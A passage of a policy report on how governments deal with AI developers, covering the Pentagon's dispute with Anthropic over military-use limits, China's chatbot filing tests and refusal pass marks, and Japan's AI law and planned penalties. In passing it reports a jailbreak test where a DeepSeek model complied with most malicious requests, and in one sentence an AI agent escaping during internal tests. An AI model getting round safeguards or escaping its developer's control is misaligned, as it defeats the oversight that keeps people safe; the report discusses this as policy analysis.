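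Such a penalty makes it harder for companies to trust one another. In the stag hunt described at the start, being careful was the better choice only if a company was more than 50 percent sure that its rival would be careful too. If the government punishes a company that is careful alone, cutting its payoff from 2 to 0, the company has to be more than 75 percent sure. The comparison assumes that refusing these uses was the careful choice, which the Pentagon disputes.

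The developers could have protected themselves by refusing the Pentagon's terms together, but that might have broken competition law. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of Washington lawyers who had jointly stopped taking court-appointed cases until the city raised their pay. AI companies would have a better motive than higher pay, but in 1978 the Court had rejected a claim by engineers that public safety justified their agreement not to compete on price.

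### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The government argues that decisions about war belong to people whom voters can remove, that nobody elected Amodei, and that the military can't plan an operation around a supplier's moral objections. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses. He supported the Pentagon in the appeal.

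Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. He argued that an officer with two minutes to respond to a swarm of attacking drones can't wait for a software company to answer the phone. Michael also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and there is no evidence that the company tried to stop it.

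The judges in the D.C. Circuit majority were also worried about how unpredictable AI is. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But this unpredictability is also a reason to listen to the developer's warning that its model isn't ready to choose whom to kill.

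Anthropic argues that a supplier may refuse to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. The company accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic also knows more than the Pentagon about how Claude fails. That knowledge supports its position on weapons more than its position on surveillance, because whether Claude can reliably identify a target is partly an engineering question, while how far the government may watch its citizens is mostly a political one.

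Both arguments can be right about the contract, because the Pentagon can insist on its clause, Anthropic can refuse it, and the two can stop doing business. But neither argument justifies punishing Anthropic in its dealings with everyone else. The Pentagon did have a reason to want more than an end to the contract, since Claude could still enter Pentagon systems through other contractors' products. But Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontractors, and that Michael's memo hadn't mentioned the problem.

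If elected officials should set the limits on how the Pentagon uses AI, Congress could do so by law. A law requiring human control over certain weapons would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied the model, so no developer would lose business by asking for the same limit.

### Effects on testing and pledges

The government also needed Anthropic, which limited the damage. The military had used Claude in its January raid in Venezuela and in the war with Iran. In April, a month after the designation, Anthropic briefed senior officials on its Mythos model before releasing it outside the company. News reports cited in Lin's ruling said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it. Anthropic's testing agreement with the Commerce Department also stayed in place, though it was renegotiated.

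Anthropic signed the Joint Commitment four days after losing in the D.C. Circuit. It may have signed to repair its relationship with the administration, or because it had supported stronger safety rules for years. No public evidence shows which reason mattered more.

The clearest sign of harm to safety work comes from the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear weapons. It had worked with Anthropic on a filter that detects dangerous questions about nuclear technology, but it issued stop-work orders to the company after Trump's February announcement. Lin's ruling doesn't specify whether the orders covered the filter, and her injunction followed within weeks.

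The dispute led more than a hundred business customers to contact Anthropic with concerns, and led one partner to switch from Claude to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

It is harder to tell whether AI companies have become less open with the government. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage professional debate about AI's risks. Their fear is reasonable, because Amodei had based his limits partly on what Anthropic learned from testing Claude. A developer that expects a similar reaction might be slower to tell officials what its model does badly. But nobody has shown that a company withheld a test result for this reason.

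Michael, the official who called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat", is now a vice chair of the White House task force that set the Joint Commitment's deadlines. Anthropic therefore has to satisfy a group he helps lead.

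## Company filing and official guidance in China and Japan

In China and Japan, AI companies deal with officials mostly through routine administrative procedures. A Chinese company must test a chatbot and file the results before offering it to the public. A Japanese company must by law cooperate with the government, but the government can't fine it for refusing. By late 2026, Japan was preparing to add penalties after some companies declined to help with an official investigation.

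### How a Chinese chatbot reaches the public

China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023. Seven agencies issued them, according to the compliance site Tech Jacks Solutions, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, leads enforcement. The rules apply to services offered to the public that can shape opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most chatbots. Research and internal use are exempt.

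A company that has trained, modified or hosted its own model has to file it with the CAC. A company that only builds an app on somebody else's filed model goes through a simpler registration, as AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?* explains. A full filing goes roughly like this:

1. The company writes its own test material. The national standard, Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), asks for a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords and at least 2,000 questions that might draw out an unsafe answer.
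2. It samples each source of training data, and drops any source in which more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy".
3. It tests the model, or hires an outside evaluator to do so.
4. It sends the results to the local branch of the CAC, along with the keywords, the test questions and its agreement with users.
5. Officials read the documents and question the model themselves.
6. If they are satisfied, the CAC adds the service to a public list and the company can launch it.

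The standard took effect on 1 November 2025 and sets these pass marks:

| What the tester checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items each of text, images and so on | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, once by hand and once by software | 1,000 questions each time | 90% acceptable |
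| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

A model can therefore give 100 bad answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. The test in the last row stops a company from passing by making its model refuse everything. Its questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so the model can't avoid those subjects.

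A model that gets 89 percent on the main test doesn't comply. The standard is officially a recommendation, but it is meant to support the filing process, so a company that ignores it takes a considerable risk. A company that fails adjusts its model and tries again. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that officials had rejected its model without making the reason clear. The company asked its peers for advice, guessed at what to change and passed on the second attempt, months after it had started.

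Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, warns that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) may take down services that launch without filing, particularly if they have many users or produce illegal content. App stores also have to check that a service complies before they list it.

For a new public service, filing works much like the release approval in Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act. A company that cut a safety test short couldn't lawfully launch until officials had accepted its filing, and the same rule would apply to its Chinese rivals. The check is much weaker after launch, because the standard only requires companies to repeat their in-house assessment after an important update. A developer in a hurry might file one model and then change it many times.

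### What the tests look for

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern politics and public order, including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and "harming the national image", as well as terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, and the rest cover commercial wrongdoing, harm to individuals and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine.

The standard's list of 31 risks does not expressly mention helping someone hack a computer network, helping someone make a pathogen, or a model escaping its developer's control, which are the dangers American and British testers concentrate on. The standard does include instructions for companies to look for hidden backdoors in their models and to watch for attacks on them. A separate, non-binding framework that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2025 covers weapons and loss of control, but the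 filing tests are mostly about social obligations.

A model can satisfy such tests and still be easy to misuse. In September 2025 the US testing body CAISI reported that the most secure model from DeepSeek, which had helped draft the Chinese standard, complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique. The American models complied with 8 percent.

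That comparison needs some caution, because the American government was testing a Chinese competitor and the models are long out of date. The testers also ran copies that anyone could download, without the keyword filters that a company can put around its own app. But the lack of filters on downloaded copies is also a weakness of the Chinese approach. The rules govern services offered to the public in mainland China, and someone who downloads a model in another country doesn't get the filters with it.

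Political control is part of China's filing process. Companies have to monitor what their users type and suspend service to anyone who repeatedly enters "illegal or unhealthy" material. A student who kept asking about the 1989 crackdown in Beijing could lose access under the same rule as someone trying to make pornography. Officials who want to copy the filing system for other purposes would have to separate political questions from other banned material, which the Chinese standard does not do.

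### Labels, children and voluntary promises

Since 1 September 2025, Chinese rules have required AI-generated content to carry both a label that people can see or hear, such as a notice on a video, and a hidden label in the file's data that identifies the service that made the content. Social media platforms must check for the hidden label and add a visible notice when they find one. They must also mark content as suspected AI-generated if they detect other signs that AI made it.

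Suppose someone makes a fake video of a mayor announcing a flood evacuation. If they upload the original file, the platform can read the hidden label and warn viewers, even if they have cropped out the visible one. If they film their screen with a phone instead, the hidden label is lost and the platform has to recognise the fake another way.

Under the rules for children, a service suitable for minors must let guardians limit the time minors spend on it, and must not sell minors things they are too young to buy. Other services must take steps to keep minors out. Chambers reports that companion apps, which imitate a person, need a security assessment by the CAC once they reach certain thresholds, such as a million registered users.

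Companies must also give copyright owners a way to complain, and they may not collect material from websites that forbid it by technical means. Signatories of the European Union's code of practice have made similar promises, but the Chinese standard also requires each company to name a person responsible for intellectual property.

The dangers of frontier AI come up mainly in voluntary commitments. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments through the AI Industry Alliance, a trade body with close ties to the industry ministry. They promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect their data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and study the risks of advanced systems.

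Like the White House pledges, these promises carry no stated penalty for breaking them. Outsiders have found little evidence that the promises led to more disclosure. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek and another signatory, Zhipu AI, failing grades for safety, though it acknowledged judging them partly by Western habits of publishing policies. A Chinese company may have done more than it disclosed, or disclosed some things only to officials.

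### Are the rules enforced?

By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing process, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. By 30 June 2026 the total had risen to 988, an average of about 38 new filings a month. Companies had also registered another 598 apps or functions that used filed models.

The filing figures show that companies take the requirement seriously, but they don't show how many models failed, how many services never filed, or whether models that passed were still safe months later. The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes the names of filed services but not their test scores.

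There are signs of enforcement. In June 2025 the CAC announced that the first stage of a campaign against the misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 apps and other AI products. Chambers also reports that the founder of Alien Chat, a companion app, faces criminal prosecution because the app generated pornography. Both examples concern the kind of content that Chinese internet regulators have policed for decades, so they are weaker evidence that anyone checks a large developer's work on hacking or biological weapons.

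Competition makes the stricter rules harder to enforce. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, considers it unclear how far officials can enforce those rules, "given the cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" in Chinese AI. For example, the standard asks companies to get consent before they train on personal information. A company that obeyed this strictly might have far less data than one that didn't, and an official who samples 4,000 items from an enormous collection might not notice that consent was missing.

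The state also wants the industry to succeed. One of the seven agencies behind the 2023 rules coordinates national industrial policy. An early draft of those rules would have given companies three months to retrain a model that had produced banned content, and included fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). The final version dropped both. In December 2025 the CAC listed the number of filings among China's technological achievements, alongside progress in chips and software, according to Xinhua's *Over 700 generative AI large model products complete filing in China* (2025). This gives the CAC some reason not to refuse many filings.

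Officials aren't always lenient with companies the state supports. Chinese developers depend on the government for permits, contracts and sometimes money, so a private warning from the CAC may be enough to change their behavior. The government seems likely to use that power firmly on political content, where it has a strong interest, and more sparingly on dangers when addressing them would slow down its best companies. This guess is hard to test because the warnings are private.

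### Japan's duty to cooperate

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The law took full effect on 1 September, according to the Cabinet Office's official page on the act, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*. The government worried that Japan was falling behind in developing and using AI, and that many people were afraid of it. It chose not to write detailed rules. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act* attributes this to "agile governance", the view that strict rules made in advance soon go out of date and may hold back innovation.

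The act puts the prime minister in charge of a headquarters made up of the whole cabinet. Article 7 requires businesses that use AI to cooperate with national and local government measures. Article 16 lets the national government gather information, analyse cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice. The act contains no penalties, but the government may publicly disclose relevant information, according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*.

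A day before the act passed, a member of parliament asked whether it would help against AI-generated child pornography and nonconsensual sexual images. The minister responsible, Minoru Kiuchi, replied that existing criminal laws would apply first. Officials would investigate and advise under Article 16 when those laws were hard to apply and people's rights were at risk, according to the parliamentary record quoted in 国会まるごとナビ's *性的ディープフェイクへAI法でどう対応するか*.

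Japanese ministries have long steered companies with informal advice, known as administrative guidance. Companies may legally refuse it, and a 1993 law forbids officials to punish them for refusing. Such advice can still be powerful when a company needs the ministry's goodwill. A Japanese bank has to keep going back to its regulator with requests, whereas an AI developer in San Francisco needs much less from the Japanese government.

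Japan's cabinet approved a basic plan for AI on 23 December 2025. The Japanese company Timewell reports that the plan provides for more than a trillion yen of investment (over $6 billion), generative AI for 100,000 public servants, and an expansion of the country's AI Safety Institute towards 200 staff. At the end of March 2026, two ministries updated their guidelines for businesses, which are also voluntary, to cover AI agents and robots. Draft rules on copyright likewise urge but don't require developers to disclose how they collect training data, according to Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement*.

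### What happened when Japan asked X to fix Grok

The best-documented use of this soft approach began in January 2026, when people were using Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, to turn photographs of real people into sexual images. Japan's Cabinet Office asked X to make immediate improvements and sent it written questions. On 16 January Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, said the company had not responded (Reuters, *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images*, 2026). She threatened to consider every option, including legal measures.

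The Japanese government made its request to X before any formal use of the AI law. It said it might issue guidance under the law if nothing improved, according to the news agency Bernama. Like the request, that guidance would not have been binding on X.

The Star's *Probe into Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026) reports that xAI, Grok's developer, announced two days before Onoda spoke that it had stopped users from editing photographs to show real people in bikinis and similar clothing. Japan deserves little of the credit for this change, because governments from Malaysia to Italy had criticised the company in the same month, and some of them could do it more harm than Japan could.

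The fix was also incomplete. CBS News' *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* describes a test in late January in which the tool still worked in Britain, the United States and the European Union. The reporters didn't test it in Japan. The result suggests that X's announcement didn't match what its product did, and a Japanese official who relied on the announcement might have closed the case too early.

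Japan can be firmer with the same company under a different law. In July 2026 the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications found that X, Google and three other companies had broken a duty to publish information under a law on large online platforms. It issued formal recommendations and demanded reports (*Recommendations, etc. Concerning Violations of the Publication Obligations*, 2026). Under that law, the ministry can follow a recommendation with an order, and a company that disobeys the order faces a fine.

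### Why Japan decided to add penalties

In October 2026 the Japanese government appointed seven experts to review the AI law. According to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), some of them said at their first meeting that voluntary information-gathering under Article 16 worked in some cases but not in others. One problem was that Article 16 refers to harm that has already occurred. Kiuchi had told parliament that officials would also act when people's rights were at risk, but the experts weren't sure the law let officials demand information that early.

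Three weeks later the group published an outline admitting that some companies had refused to cooperate with a government investigation under Article 16. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026) notes that the outline doesn't name the companies or describe the investigation, so outsiders can't tell whether X was one of them. But the admission is direct evidence that the duty to cooperate had failed to make some companies do so.

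The Japanese government's AI strategy panel outlined a bill on 27 November that would add binding duties for a small group of companies, according to the Jiji Press report *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). The government wants to finish the bill soon and submit it to parliament.

| | The 2025 act | The November 2026 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| **Who has duties** | Businesses that use AI | Providers of highly capable AI with a certain number of users in Japan, including foreign companies |
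| **What they must do** | Cooperate with the government | Guard against hacking, terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, and models behaving unexpectedly |
| **What officials learn** | What companies choose to tell them | Reports of serious harm, and answers to official requests |
| **What happens if a company refuses** | Advice and perhaps publicity | A recommendation, then an order, with penalties for disobeying |

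Companies could face fines of up to 100 million yen, about $628,000, and individuals up to a year in prison, according to *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026). The maximum fine is smaller than California's for a single violation and far smaller than the European Union's. Executives may worry more about prison, at least if they live in Japan or travel there.

The working group called its penalties "indirect" because a company would face punishment only for withholding a report or disobeying officials, not for neglecting safety itself. Suppose a developer skips a biological weapons test to release its model before a rival, and Japanese officials find out a month later. If the developer runs the test when they tell it to, it faces no penalty and keeps its month's lead. The proposals will therefore probably do more to get information out of companies than to discourage them from rushing.

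That may still be useful, because the companies that ignored the earlier investigation would now risk a fine, and officials could ask for information while a danger was developing. But the group hadn't decided how capable a model must be to fall under the law, and the duties are aimed at companies that provide AI as a service. Unless the final bill also covers development, it might not apply to an agent that escaped during a developer's internal tests, as OpenAI's did in July.

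### Flexibility and discretion

Both countries can adjust quickly. Chinese companies are supposed to update their keywords every week and their test questions every month, so a new trick for getting around safeguards could be in the tests within weeks. Japan's review went from its first meeting to an outline of a bill in a month. Officials in both countries also hear from developers regularly, which should help them notice when a rule isn't working, as Japan did when it found that its own law was too weak.

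The drawback is that outsiders see very little. A Chinese company may not learn why its model failed, and its customers can't compare its score with a competitor's. This secrecy wastes much of the value of testing every chatbot, because a careful company gets no public credit for scoring 99 percent when the pass mark is 90. It also gives officials wide discretion, which they could use to favour one company or delay another. Officials could fix some of this by publishing scores, as American and British testers did in 2024.

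Companies have considerable influence over the rules in both countries. About 40 organisations drafted the Chinese standard, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and a research institute of the police ministry. The companies' engineers presumably know which tests are realistic, but the companies also had an interest in pass marks that their own models could reach.

In Japan, the working group heard from six companies on 11 November. A week later it published an outline that matched many of their requests. Anthropic told the group that voluntary efforts were not enough and supported binding rules for the most advanced developers. Google asked it to avoid duties that apply before release and to limit incident reports to cases such as those that had actually caused serious damage in Japan. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, wanted foreign companies to face the same rules so that the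 burden wouldn't fall mainly on domestic ones. The Cabinet Office published most of the companies' submissions but kept those of OpenAI and the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI private.

Official guidance can also give companies an excuse to stop competing. In the early 1970s Japan's oil refiners agreed through their trade association to limit production, while the trade ministry was advising the industry on how much to refine. A Tokyo court ruled in 1980 that the agreement had been illegal, but acquitted the association's officials because the ministry's guidance had led them to believe it was allowed. AI developers that slowed down together on a Japanese ministry's advice might try the same defence. A written order with published terms would make it harder for them to claim that they had misunderstood.
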